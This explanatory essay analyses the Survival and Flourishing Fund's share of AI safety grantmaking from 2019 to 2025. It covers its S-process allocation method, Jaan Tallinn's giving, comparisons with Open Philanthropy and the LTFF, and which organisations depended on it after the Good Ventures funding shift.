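# The Survival and Flourishing Fund's place in AI safety funding

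## What the fund is, how its share is measured, and its first years (2019–2021)

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) is a programme, begun in 2019, that helps a few wealthy donors decide which organisations to support. Its stated concern is the long-term survival and flourishing of sentient life. Most of its money now goes to AI safety, meaning research and policy work that aims to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing a catastrophe. The principal donor is Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who co-founded Skype. *He's worried A.I. may destroy humanity* (Kahn, 2020), a profile in *Fortune*, described Tallinn as the technology investor who had arguably done the most about the danger from AI, though he was far less well known than Elon Musk.

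Open Philanthropy has long funded more AI safety work than any other grantmaker. SFF was an obvious place to apply for organisations that Open Philanthropy turned down. How much of an alternative SFF offered depends partly on its size relative to the rest of the field, and that figure varies a good deal with what one counts.

### Who recommends and who pays

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) describes itself as a "virtual fund". It gathers applications and runs the evaluation. The donors, whom it calls funders, then make the grants. Its starting money, about $2 million, came from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a charity that had received it from Tallinn. Andrew Critch, a mathematician and AI researcher who had co-founded BERI, set up SFF with Tallinn's support.

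Tallinn paid directly for about $23.1 million of the $26.8 million in published grants from late 2019 to the end of 2021, or 86 per cent. SFF's own account supplied $2.2 million. Jed McCaleb, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur, gave about $1 million over four rounds, and the Casey and Family Foundation made a single grant of $500,000. The Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with large-scale risks, paid for some grants in 2023. Tallinn was the only funder named in Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) and *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025).

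SFF calls its procedure the S-process, short for "simulation process". A small group of evaluators, called recommenders, read the applications and draw a curve for each applicant showing how much good the next dollar would do. The funders draw similar curves for the recommenders, which determine how much money each recommender directs. An algorithm then has the recommenders take turns giving $1,000 to the applicant whose next dollar is worth most on their curves. In an example with two recommenders, Ana and Ben direct $100,000 each. Ana values the first dollar to a theory project at 9 and the first dollar to a policy institute at 6. Her values fall in a straight line, reaching zero at $200,000 for the project and $600,000 for the institute. Ben sees no value in the theory project and values the first dollar to the institute at 8, with his values also falling in a straight line to zero at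 $600,000. All of Ben's money goes to the institute. Ana's goes to the theory project until she values the next dollar to either applicant equally, which happens when each has about $86,000, and she then divides the rest between them. The theory project ends with about $91,000 and the institute with about $109,000.

A committee that averaged the two sets of values would have given the theory project nothing. The average value of the project's first dollar is 4.5, while the institute's starts at 7 and is still about 4.7 after it receives the whole $200,000. A committee that required both votes would also have refused the project. Under the S-process, Ben's low opinion affects only how his own money is allocated, unless he can persuade Ana to change her mind. This was deliberate. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2019-Q4 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2019) explains that the system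 generally favours things that at least one recommender is excited to fund.

Funders can adjust the final amounts the algorithm produces, and they can also make grants that the process did not endorse. In the 2019 and 2020 rounds, any recommender could veto the group's public endorsement of a grant. Funders might still pay a vetoed grant, but it would not appear on the round's list, so the early lists may understate what the funders paid. The recommenders in the second round of 2021 agreed to give up this veto, partly because anyone who had it and did not use it would seem to approve of every grant.

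### The other funders

*An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, a post last updated in January 2025 that adds up grants across the field, dates Open Philanthropy's founding to 2017 and lists Holden Karnofsky, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna as its founders. Open Philanthropy's own staff find and investigate grants in global health and farm animal welfare as well as AI, and about 12 per cent of its giving had gone to AI safety. It changed its name to Coefficient Giving in late 2025.

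Good Ventures, the foundation of Tuna and Facebook co-founder Moskovitz, supplies most of the money that Open Philanthropy directs. Its decision in 2024 to withdraw from some fields therefore limited what Open Philanthropy could support.

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) makes much smaller grants, often to individuals who want to retrain or do independent research. Its median AI safety grant was $25,000, compared with $100,000 at SFF and $257,000 at Open Philanthropy. It belongs to EA Funds, a group of funds within effective altruism, the movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. Both Open Philanthropy and SFF have given money to LTFF.

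### What counts toward a share

SFF's share of AI safety funding is its grants divided by everybody's, and both numbers are open to argument.

SFF has never funded only AI work. Of the $19.4 million it awarded in 2021, about $5.1 million (26 per cent) went to recipients whose main subject was clearly AI, such as David Krueger's research group at Cambridge and the Centre for the Governance of AI. The figure rises to $10.7 million (56 per cent) if it includes the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), the discussion forum LessWrong and its operator Lightcone Infrastructure, the Center on Long-Term Risk, and the Topos Institute, a mathematics research group. Much of the rest had little to do with AI. The Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters received $1.15 million, and smaller sums went to charter cities and cryonics.

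The fund's total also depends on which grants are counted. For the second half of 2023, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) announced $21.29 million, but $9.62 million of that came from Lightspeed Grants, a separate programme with its own evaluators and with Tallinn as its largest funder. The total also included $1 million that Tallinn had decided by himself to give to a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The S-process itself had recommended $9.16 million.

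SFF's share also depends on the total it is measured against. Its share of grantmakers' spending compares it only with other philanthropic funders, while its share of all spending also counts companies, governments and universities. The *Overview* estimates that DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and the start-up Conjecture together spent about $32 million a year on safety research, with a range of $19 million to $54 million. This is a rough calculation based on guesses about team sizes and salaries. A fund that gives $10 million of a $60 million philanthropic total has a 17 per cent share, which falls to 11 per cent when the companies' $32 million is added to the total.

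A single large gift can exceed all other funding in a year. In 2021 the Future of Life Institute received cryptocurrency worth $665 million, which the *Overview* leaves out of its chart of the field. Counting that gift as AI safety funding would put SFF's share for the year below 3 per cent. In the same year, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest AI safety organisations, received $15.6 million from an anonymous donor and $4 million from Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin. Together, those two gifts slightly exceeded all of SFF's grants for 2021.

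Timing also distorts the yearly figures. Open Philanthropy's 2021 grant of $11 million to the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a research centre at Berkeley, covered five years. The grant is larger than either of SFF's rounds that year if it is all counted in 2021, but it averages $2.2 million a year over its term.

SFF's 2021 rounds awarded $2.1 million to the LTFF, which then regranted the money, so adding the two funds' totals together counts it twice. The *Overview* avoids double counting Open Philanthropy's money by removing its gifts to the LTFF before adding up the totals.

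### Tallinn's giving outside SFF

SFF's totals are also a poor measure of what Tallinn himself gave. In *Jaan Tallinn's Philanthropic Pledge*, he committed to giving at least 20,000 times the year's lowest price of ether, the Ethereum network's currency, in each year from 2020 to 2024. He then published his "endpoint grants", a term meant to exclude money that goes to other funds for regranting. The table covers four of the five years and compares his figures with the totals of SFF's rounds, which include other funders' money.

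| Year | Pledged minimum | Tallinn's endpoint grants | All SFF rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | about $2M | $4.3M | $5.4M |
| 2021 | $14.4M | $22M | $19.4M |
| 2023 | $23.8M | $44M | $42.3M |
| 2024 | $42M | $51M | $24.0M |

Tallinn wrote in *Jaan Tallinn's 2020 Philanthropy Overview* that most of his giving that year had gone through SFF. SFF's grant lists support this, showing about $3.6 million of his $4.3 million for 2020. For 2021, they show $18.4 million of $22 million. His figures and SFF's match only roughly, however. In *Jaan Tallinn's 2021 Philanthropy Overview*, he counted $1.9 million to regranting organisations, but SFF's lists for that year show $2.8 million from him to just two of them, so he must have counted some awards in a different year. He also said that he had left a "substantial charitable project" out of the figures, and that the S-process alone could not handle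 the sums that the price of ether might oblige him to give.

*Jaan Tallinn's 2023 Philanthropy Overview* reports a total close to that of SFF's rounds if Lightspeed is counted among them. *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 Philanthropy Overview*, however, reports $51 million in endpoint grants, more than twice what SFF's rounds awarded that year. Late payments are unlikely to explain the $27 million difference. Some of Tallinn's giving outside SFF went to joint ventures. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists him among the backers of a research fund of over $10 million that four AI companies helped start in 2023. Tallinn's own totals are therefore the better measure of how much one donor mattered to AI safety, while SFF's better measure what its recommenders controlled.

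### The first rounds

SFF made its first grants, totaling $880,000 from its own account, in the third quarter of 2019, and ran its first S-process round at the end of that year. *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* lists the totals of the five S-process rounds. Open Philanthropy's AI grants varied widely from year to year, so the last column below uses a smoothed figure. The *Overview* puts Open Philanthropy's AI safety giving since 2017 at about $336 million, an average of roughly $45 million a year.

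| Year | SFF grants | SFF total | SFF as a share of its total plus $45M |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $0.88M and $2.01M | $2.89M | 6% |
| 2020 | $1.82M and $3.625M | $5.45M | 11% |
| 2021 | $9.756M and $9.609M | $19.37M | 30% |

These percentages overstate SFF's share, because they compare all of its grants with Open Philanthropy's AI grants alone. Counting only SFF's AI grants lowers the 2021 figure to 19 per cent on the broad definition and 10 per cent on the narrow one. Estimates from the time suggest a similar scale. The careers charity 80,000 Hours used Open Philanthropy's grants database to estimate that effective altruist spending on AI safety in 2019 was about $40 million. The philosopher Toby Ord guessed that the world had spent between $10 million and $50 million on reducing AI risk in 2020, so SFF's grants that year could be anywhere from a tenth to half of the total.

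SFF's recommenders were six people with other jobs. Open Philanthropy, by contrast, had more than 40 staff and made 311 grants in 2019, according to its *Our Progress in 2019 and Plans for 2020*. Karnofsky reported in *Our Progress in 2020 and Plans for 2021* that it made over $200 million in grants across all its fields in 2020.

The jump in 2021 came mostly from the price of ether, which raised Tallinn's pledged minimum about sevenfold in a year. The main recipients also changed. In the first S-process round, the largest grant was $300,000 to the Longevity Research Institute for work on ageing. A year later, the largest recipients were CHAI, with $779,000, and MIRI, with $543,000, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2020-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2020). When a reader asked about the longevity grant, Tallinn replied that he had always thought extending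 human life was less important than extending the life of civilisation.

SFF was already an important funder for some recipients. EA Funds' *May 2021* (2021), a report on the LTFF's grants, said that the fund spent $1.4 million in 2020 and mentioned an application to SFF for $1 million to $1.5 million. SFF's two awards to the LTFF in 2021 totaled 1.5 times what the LTFF had spent in 2020. SFF mattered less to CHAI, whose five-year grant from Open Philanthropy was far larger than anything it received from SFF.

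### How insiders judged it

Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2021-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021) names three of the six recommenders for the second round of 2021: Beth Barnes, Oliver Habryka and Zvi Mowshowitz. One of the six praised the others but thought the group had more money than good places to put it. On this account, any of them alone would have handed back a substantial part of the $9.6 million, and they came close to spending it only by pooling their favourites. Enthusiasm then mattered less than the theory suggests, because an applicant needed only to convince one recommender that a grant was better than nothing. Some six- or seven-figure grants went out after very little investigation.

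The shape of the curves also favored large requests. By default, the value a recommender assigned to each additional dollar fell in a straight line from the first dollar to the last useful one. An applicant that could plausibly use $1 million was therefore still worth half its starting value per dollar after receiving $500,000, while one that asked for $100,000 and could use no more was worth almost nothing per additional dollar as it neared that amount. Recommenders also couldn't enter negative values, so a project that five of them thought harmful could still receive money from the sixth. The same critic proposed allowing negative values so that the objection would at least be visible.

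The criticism most relevant to SFF as an alternative to Open Philanthropy was that most of the round had gone to organisations that openly identified with effective altruism, and that reputations within the movement had shaped the decisions, even though SFF had no formal tie to it. The critic was an avowed sceptic of effective altruism, so the claim should be discounted somewhat, but the grant list supports it. The LTFF and its sister fund for building up the movement together received 22 per cent of the round. Habryka, one of the recommenders, was also on the LTFF's management team that year, although SFF's rules barred recommenders from funding applicants with whom they had a conflict of interest. In 2021, then, SFF gave AI safety groups another source of money, but less reliably an independent assessment of their work.

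## SFF becomes the second-largest funder after the collapse of FTX (2022–2023)

In February 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX set up a grantmaking arm, the FTX Future Fund, with interests close to SFF's and far more money. In July the fund's leaders reported disbursing $132 million in grants and investments across all their causes. The *Overview* puts the fund's AI safety spending between February and August at about $32 million. SFF's two rounds in 2022 gave about $7 million to recipients clearly focused on AI, or $9 million including borderline cases such as Lightcone and the Topos Institute.

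About 70 per cent of that $7 million was a single Future Fund grant of $5 million to the research lab Ought, for an assistant built on language models. The fund also gave $1.5 million to Lionel Levine, a mathematician at Cornell, for alignment theory, which studies how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, and the Future Fund closed. Many recipients of grants made after 11 August had to return the money, so the *Overview* counts only grants made before August. The $32 million figure may still be too high, because FTX may never have paid some of the earlier grants.

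SFF was a minor funder of AI safety that year. The LTFF paid out $12.16 million across all its causes between January 2022 and April 2023 (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, *April 2023*). If two thirds of that went to AI, the proportion the *Overview* uses for 2023, the LTFF was spending about $6 million a year on it, not much less than SFF. With Open Philanthropy's smoothed $45 million and the Future Fund's $32 million included, SFF's share of grantmakers' spending comes to between 8 and 10 per cent.

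### The 2023 rounds

SFF then more than doubled its giving. The Survival and Flourishing Fund published an estimate before each round and a total afterwards:

| Round | Estimate | Total |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2022 | $5M–$10M | $8.063M |
| Second half of 2022 | $8M | $10M |
| First half of 2023 | $10M | $21M |
| Second half of 2023 | $9M–$21M | $21.29M |

The largest grants went increasingly to technical AI safety groups. Redwood Research received the largest grant in the first round of 2022, $1.27 million (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2022). The Alignment Research Center (ARC) received the largest in the next round, $2.18 million (Survival and Flourishing Fund, *SFF-2022-H2 S-Process Recommendations*, 2022). In the early 2023 round, ARC's evaluations team, which tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, received $3.25 million, and FAR AI, another research organisation, received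 $3.09 million. But that round also included $1.24 million for the prediction market Manifold and $700,000 for a Harvard laboratory's work on meiosis (Survival and Flourishing Fund, *SFF-2023-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, 2023).

Tallinn was the only funder in 2022. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) joined him in 2023, but its contribution to that year's first round is hard to determine because SFF did not divide the grants between the two funders in its announcement and credits all of them to Tallinn in its full grant list. In a comment on the post by Austin (2023), *Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2023 H1 recs*, Vipul Naik suggested comparing the round with FLI's own grant list.

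The Future of Life Institute's *2023 Annual Report* (2025) lists $1.858 million for FAR AI. That is exactly the $2.028 million SFF had recommended minus the $170,000 FAR AI had already received as a speculation grant, an early payment that a volunteer with a budget can make before a round ends. The same subtraction gives FLI's $481,000 for a collaboration with the Center for Human-Compatible AI. FLI's grants to Ought, the Center for AI Safety and the University of Chicago's Existential Risk Laboratory match SFF's recommendations in full, and it paid part of the awards to Redwood and ARC's evaluations team. These seven grants total exactly $5 million, so FLI had probably set aside that sum for the round.

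For the second round, the Survival and Flourishing Fund did publish which funder paid for each grant, and FLI's grants total $1.55 million. That brings FLI's contribution for the year to about $6.5 million, or 15 per cent of the combined total. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2023-H2 Grant Round Application Announcement* (2023) set out FLI's own priorities alongside Tallinn's. The same round was the first open to for-profit companies, and Tallinn was expected to pay for most or all of their grants.

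### Lightspeed Grants

The other large addition in 2023 was the $9.62 million from Lightspeed Grants, which Lightcone ran. Habryka, who announced the programme, thought existing grantmakers asked too much of applicants and took too long. He also complained of "donor chicken", in which each donor waits to see whether another will pay first. Lightspeed's application was meant to take an hour or two, and the programme promised most applicants an answer within 60 days, with a 14-day route for urgent cases.

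Its algorithm was a variation on the S-process. Each evaluator first spent a budget as if nobody else were taking part. If four evaluators all wanted to give an organisation the same $1,000, the organisation received it once, and each evaluator paid $250 and got $750 back to spend on their next choice. The calculation repeated until almost nothing was left to refund.

Lightspeed started with a budget of $5 million and received about 600 applications requesting roughly $150 million in total. It recommended 95 grants, with a median of about $55,000. Some were very small, such as $10,600 for one person to retrain in alignment research. SFF considered Lightspeed's decisions when setting its own amounts, so that applicants to both would not get too much.

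Lightspeed's grants and FLI's money together account for two thirds of the $24 million increase in SFF's announced total from 2022 to 2023. The amount that SFF's own recommenders directed for Tallinn grew considerably less than the announced total did.

### SFF's share in 2023

The *Overview* takes its figures for the main funders from their grant databases. It counts work meant to reduce risks from advanced AI, including human extinction, and leaves out projects on fairness, privacy, disinformation and unemployment. For 2023 it arrives at $46 million from Open Philanthropy and $30 million from SFF, including Lightspeed. The LTFF's $4.3 million is an estimate based on its total giving of $6.67 million. SFF's share falls as the calculation takes in more of the field:

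| Spending counted | Running total | SFF's share |
|---|---|---|
| Three grantmakers: $46M + $30M + $4.3M | $80.3M | 37% |
| Companies: add $32M | $112.3M | 27% |
| Academic research: add $11M | $123.3M | 24% |

The 37 per cent is SFF's share of grantmakers' spending, and the 24 per cent is its share of all spending. Among grantmakers, SFF was clearly the second-largest funder, spending about seven times as much as the LTFF. Its share had roughly quadrupled since 2022, though the 2022 figure is based on an average for Open Philanthropy.

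The $30 million figure is uncertain. Lightcone, the Center on Long-Term Risk, the LTFF and the Topos Institute received about $4.4 million from SFF and Lightspeed in 2023. Leaving all of them out would reduce SFF's share of grantmakers' spending to 34 per cent. The figure may also be too low, because the *Overview* gives the award to ARC's evaluations team as $325,000, a tenth of the real amount. If that error carried into the total, SFF's AI grants came to nearly $33 million and its share was almost 40 per cent.

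Removing Lightspeed's grants makes a bigger difference. Even if all of them went to AI, which is not quite true, about $20.4 million remains, or 25 per cent of the three grantmakers' spending. This better measures how much funding depended on SFF's own evaluation, although it still includes a few grants that Tallinn or the speculation grantmakers decided on separately.

The denominator also leaves out most individual donors and the grants FLI made outside SFF, such as $500,000 to the Center for Humane Technology. One reader asked about Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors. The author replied that it was a smaller funder and that much of its money seemed to come from Open Philanthropy. Another reader argued that "AI safety" should refer to a branch of research, and that activism and policy belonged to a wider effort to reduce the risks. SFF funded both research and policy work,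 so applying that definition strictly would reduce both SFF's total and the overall total.

The figures for companies and universities are much less reliable than the grant data. The company estimate doubles researchers' salaries to cover other costs, which probably allows too little for computing. The academic figure adds a guess of $1 million to a $10 million contribution from the US National Science Foundation, whose programme Open Philanthropy partly funded. SFF's share of all spending ranges from 15 per cent using the highest estimates for both groups to 30 per cent using the lowest. This range excludes the £100 million that the British government promised to a new AI taskforce in April 2023. Spending a fifth of that within the year would have reduced SFF's share from 24 to about 20 per cent.

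### Whom each funder reached

Open Philanthropy's median AI safety grant was about two and a half times the size of SFF's. Its mean grant was six times as large ($1.67 million compared with $274,000) because it made a few very large grants. At those mean sizes, SFF's $30 million would fund about 110 grants, and Open Philanthropy's $46 million would fund about 28.

A new group that needed two or three salaries was therefore more typical of SFF's recipients than of Open Philanthropy's. The LTFF better suited people seeking a few months' support, and its 327 grants in the period covered by Bergal and colleagues averaged $37,000. Lightspeed moved Tallinn's money towards these smaller applicants. The *Overview* counts Lightspeed's grants as SFF's, which probably lowered SFF's median.

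SFF was also sometimes the larger backer of an established organisation. FAR AI received about $4 million through SFF and Lightspeed in 2023, compared with a $460,000 grant from Open Philanthropy that July. The Center for AI Safety received more from Open Philanthropy, which gave it $4 million in April. SFF and Lightspeed gave it about $930,000 over the year, plus $600,000 for its separate advocacy arm. Open Philanthropy also gave $6.9 million to the research institute Epoch, which received no grant on either of SFF's 2023 lists.

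Open Philanthropy preferred large grants partly because it was short of staff, or at least the shortage made that preference hard to change. Ajeya Cotra, who worked there, said in September 2023 that its AI teams did not have enough people to evaluate every plausible application. She was then its only grantmaker focused mainly on technical AI safety. A group could therefore fail to get money from Open Philanthropy without anyone having judged its work to be poor, and SFF was useful simply because other people would read the application.

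### New grantmakers and shared donors

A survey of the funding landscape posted on the EA Forum in autumn 2023 counted five grantmakers that had started that year: Lightspeed, Manifund's regranting programme, the Nonlinear Network, the Foresight Institute's AI fund and Meta Charity Funders, which supports effective altruist organisations rather than AI work in particular. The survey found no figure for Nonlinear, but the other four had committed between $8.5 million and $9.7 million in total.

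The authors thought a variety of well-funded grantmakers was valuable, but they could not tell how much of this money was additional. More than half of it was Lightspeed's initial $5 million, which came mainly from Tallinn. The LTFF also relied heavily on one funder, Open Philanthropy, which had supplied about 40 per cent of its funding in 2022 and was now switching from direct grants to matching other people's donations, up to $3.5 million. The LTFF expected to fall short by $450,000 a month, so the $762,000 that SFF and Lightspeed recommended for it in late 2023 would have covered less than two months of the shortfall.

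The alignment researcher John Wentworth wrote in July 2023 that grantmakers who used to complain of a lack of good projects were now short of funds, the reverse of what an SFF recommender had reported in 2021. The survey was cautious about the evidence of a shortage, since 600 applications to Lightspeed did not mean 600 projects worth funding.

They also saw a problem with having more places to apply. One grantmaker may reject a project as harmful, and another may then fund it without knowing why it was rejected. If grantmakers copy each other's refusals to avoid this, applicants lose the benefit of a second opinion. In 2023 the funds' opinions were already not fully independent. Habryka had been an SFF recommender and co-wrote the LTFF's April report, and Lightcone, which ran Lightspeed, received $2.1 million through SFF that year.

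## Which organisations relied on SFF when Good Ventures withdrew from some fields (2024)

In June 2024 Good Ventures announced that it would leave a few sub-causes and, by default, stop entering new ones. Open Philanthropy could support work in those areas only if it found another donor. Good Ventures was cutting less than 5 per cent of its yearly giving and less than 10 per cent of its giving to any one field. Ten per cent of the $63.6 million that Open Philanthropy gave to AI safety in 2024 would be about $6.4 million, or roughly half of SFF's AI grants that year. The loss could still be severe for an organisation that had relied on Open Philanthropy for much of its budget.

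### What Good Ventures stopped funding

Neither foundation published a list of the areas or organisations affected, according to the opening post of *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures funding shift?* Outsiders learned about them from staff, applicants and other donors. Alexander Berger, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, cited research on whether digital minds could deserve moral consideration as one example. Others named Republican-leaning think tanks, outreach to high-school students, and the rationality community, a network of people interested in reasoning and AI risk that formed around LessWrong.

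Good Ventures said it had expanded too quickly. Each new field took up its leaders' time, and they wanted to fund fewer fields, in which they believed more strongly. It stressed that Open Philanthropy's staff had not made the decision and acknowledged that it was probably passing up good opportunities.

Moskovitz explained the decision in more personal terms in comments on the EA Forum, effective altruism's main discussion site. He wrote that every field took some of his energy, which was harder to justify where he lacked conviction, as with insect welfare. He was concerned with what he himself was responsible for, though readers had treated the decision as a matter of reputation. He no longer wanted to find out that he had funded a platform for someone he loathed.

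A reader suggested that Moskovitz endow an independent grantmaker, which could fund unusual work without involving him. He had once proposed this, but his team convinced him that critics would blame him anyway. Many people in San Francisco already associated him with Chesa Boudin, a controversial district attorney, because a group that received a 2019 grant for unrelated work later supported Boudin. Moskovitz had not voted for Boudin. Tallinn was more willing to delegate, and SFF was largely a way for him to do so.

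Habryka, whose organisation lost its funding, called the policy a blacklist. He said that an organisation doing any excluded work risked losing support for all its other work, including AI safety. Moskovitz replied that he could not know every grantee and had needed to draw the lines broadly. Open Philanthropy reported in October 2025 that Good Ventures had become open to work on digital minds and would consider some right-of-centre AI policy and futurism case by case, but it did not mention the rationality community.

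### Todd's case for other donors

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, was a recommender in SFF's 2024 round. Writing in a personal capacity, he argued that the withdrawal had made other people's donations unusually valuable. More than half of philanthropic AI safety money came from Good Ventures, and he guessed that the groups it would not fund had recently had access to only about 25 per cent of the total. He estimated that, to get funding in the SFF round, these groups had to do 1.5 to 3 times as much good per dollar as Open Philanthropy required of the projects it funded.

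These are one person's estimates. Todd had just compared the applicants, which makes his figure for the funding bar somewhat more credible, but he didn't publish a calculation for it. He also included groups that had trouble getting Open Philanthropy's money for reasons unrelated to the 2024 decision. Some think tanks outside the United States did not want to appear to be under an American funder's influence. Other applicants had failed to persuade Open Philanthropy's staff, and Todd thought the staff were sometimes wrong.

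SFF had planned to give between $5 million and $15 million but announced $19.86 million, including $850,000 in speculation grants that exceeded what the recommenders later endorsed. Todd attributed the overspend to the number of good opportunities. SFF also listed the organisations that would have received more if the round had been $5 million or $10 million larger, though Todd warned that recommenders had thought less carefully about those amounts. His own suggestions included SecureBio, which works on biological risks. SFF recommended about $250,000 for it, and he would have been happy to see it get $1 million.

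Twelve recommenders worked in three tracks, directing $11.78 million through the Main Track, $3.29 million through the Freedom Track and $2.26 million through the Fairness Track. SFF also gave $1.69 million to a simulated recommender whose values were the average of everyone's, which partly offset the S-process's usual tendency to favour projects that one person loves. The Future Society, an AI policy group, received its entire $97,000 from the simulated recommender.

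### SFF's share in 2024

The *Overview*'s figures for 2024 show total spending by the three main grantmakers barely changing while SFF's part of it fell by more than half:

| Funder | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | $46M | $63.6M |
| SFF | $30M | $13.2M |
| LTFF | $4.3M | $4M |
| Total | $80.3M | $80.8M |
| SFF's share of grantmakers' spending | 37% | 16% |

With the earlier estimates for companies ($32 million) and universities ($11 million) included, SFF's share of all spending was about 11 per cent, down from 24 per cent. The true share was probably lower, because the companies' safety teams had probably grown since those estimates.

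More than half of SFF's $16.8 million decline came from the absence of Lightspeed's $9.62 million. Habryka said that he had stopped working on Lightspeed largely because Open Philanthropy would no longer fund Lightcone's projects other than LessWrong. If so, Open Philanthropy's choices helped to shrink the main alternative to its own funding. Tallinn's own giving rose, from $44 million to $51 million in endpoint grants.

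The $13.2 million may be too low. A separate tally, which sorted the round's grants by guessing at each recipient's subject, found $15.0 million for AI and left several smaller grants unsorted, including MIRI's. That figure would raise SFF's share to 18 per cent. Some of the difference may come from the Fairness Track, because the *Overview* does not count work on fairness as AI safety. The *Overview* is also based on the $19.86 million round, although SFF awarded $24.0 million over the year. Even if all the remaining $4.1 million had gone to AI, SFF's share would have been only about 20 per cent.

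SFF mattered more to groups that Good Ventures would not fund. If only a quarter of the $80.8 million was open to them, as Todd guessed, SFF's $13.2 million would be 65 per cent of that $20.2 million. This is an upper bound on SFF's role because it counts all of SFF's AI grants as money for excluded groups, when much of it went to organisations that Open Philanthropy could also support, such as FAR AI. The calculation also leaves out individual donors, some of whom gave a great deal. With the *Overview*'s estimates for the Future of Life Institute, the regranting platform Manifund and smaller sources included, funding from outside Open Philanthropy came to $24.7 million, of which SFF supplied 53 per cent.

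According to the grant list, eight recipients that Todd named as excluded or poorly served together received about $5.3 million, or 40 per cent of SFF's AI total. Half of this went to the Center for AI Safety and its advocacy arm, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, received $1.08 million, and the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation received $518,000.

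### Lightcone Infrastructure

Lightcone runs LessWrong and Lighthaven, a conference campus in Berkeley. Open Philanthropy had begun to withdraw from Lightcone before Good Ventures' announcement. Its *Lightcone Infrastructure General Support 2023* (2023) describes two grants totalling $2.96 million over two years, including a $370,000 "exit grant" for work other than LessWrong. Eli Rose, who had worked on several of the grants, later wrote that Good Ventures made its decision before Open Philanthropy had settled whether to keep funding Lightcone. He was unsure what Open Philanthropy would have decided, though he thought LessWrong had done a lot of good.

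By November 2024 Lightcone had about $200,000 in the bank and needed $3 million for the next 12 months, according to Habryka's *The Lightcone is nothing without its people* (2024). SFF's recommendation of $513,500 was 17 per cent of the amount it needed. A year earlier SFF had given Lightcone $2.1 million, and Vitalik Buterin and Jed McCaleb had given $1 million each.

SFF's rules kept it from filling the funding gap. About half of SFF's recommenders usually had to stay out of decisions on Lightcone because they were friends with Lightcone's staff. Lightcone had spent much of the previous year in a legal dispute with FTX's bankruptcy estate over money from the Future Fund. Tallinn and SFF's parent organisation contributed $1.7 million to the settlement, partly as an advance on later grants. Tallinn would therefore pay only half of what SFF recommended for Lightcone until he had held back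 $1.29 million.

Lightcone also depended on Tallinn for its mortgage on Lighthaven. The interest cost $1 million a year, nearly twice what SFF recommended for Lightcone in 2024. Lightcone could not pay the instalment due that November and negotiated a delay until March.

Individual donors then kept Lightcone going. Donations in 2025 roughly covered its net spending of $3.1 million, and SFF and the EA Infrastructure Fund helped it make the delayed interest payment. For 2026 it sought $2 million to continue as before. Habryka expected to close the organisation and sell Lighthaven if it raised less than $1.4 million. SFF pledged to match 12.5 per cent of donations up to $2.6 million, half the 25 per cent Lightcone had applied for because of the settlement. SFF could therefore add at most $325,000, a ninth of the resulting total. SFF helped Lightcone survive, but after 2023 it paid for a fairly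 small part of the budget.

### MIRI and the Center for AI Safety

MIRI received only $54,000 from SFF in 2024, all from the Freedom Track. In late 2020 it had been one of SFF's two largest recipients, with $543,000. The recommenders may have thought that an organisation with large reserves had little use for more money, rather than thinking badly of its work. MIRI had received two large gifts totalling $19.6 million in 2021. It may have spent much of that by 2024, but its survival could hardly have depended on $54,000.

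SFF gave far more to the Center for AI Safety ($1.15 million) and its Action Fund ($1.62 million). These were the two largest grants on the list and made up 14 per cent of the round. Together the two organisations had received about $1.5 million through SFF and Lightspeed in 2023. Todd reported that Open Philanthropy was not funding them, though it had given the Center $4 million in April 2023.

If the $4 million was meant for a single year, the increase could not fully replace a grant of that size. SFF was also not the Center's only other institutional backer, since the Future of Life Institute had paid the full amount SFF recommended for the Center in early 2023. The evidence that the Action Fund depended on SFF is stronger. Volunteers with speculation budgets had already sent it $1.12 million before the round ended, an unusually large sum to come from those budgets. Todd thought both organisations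 could use more funding.

### Small groups

SFF's importance to small groups varied just as much. It recommended $213,000 for the Topos Institute, the mathematics research group, again entirely through the Freedom Track. But Topos Institute's *Supporters* also lists McCaleb, the quantum computing company Quantinuum, and American and British government research agencies, so losing SFF would have hurt Topos but left it with other backers.

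The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, received $505,000, of which the Freedom Track supplied $352,000. In April 2025 the group published *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of how advanced AI might develop. Habryka, whose team at Lightcone built the website, estimated that the project cost the two organisations roughly $750,000 combined. SFF's recommendation equalled about two thirds of that, but it was for general support and may have paid for other work too. Lightcone planned to collaborate with the group on a sequel in 2026.

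Some organisations found replacement money elsewhere. A staff member at the research group Rethink Priorities wrote in *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures funding shift?* that McCaleb's Navigation Fund had promised to support the group's insect welfare work through 2026. The group had also raised some money for research on digital minds, but had no long-term commitments for it. SFF recommended $99,000 for Rethink Priorities in 2024, so McCaleb's fund may have replaced more of the lost money than SFF did.

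### Whether SFF was a counterweight

Calling SFF a counterweight to Open Philanthropy could mean that SFF gave as much money, funded what Open Philanthropy would not, or judged the same applicants independently.

Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants were about 1.5 times SFF's in 2023 and nearly five times SFF's in 2024. Tallinn's $51 million in endpoint grants comes closer, but it includes causes other than AI, and SFF's recommenders controlled at most half of it.

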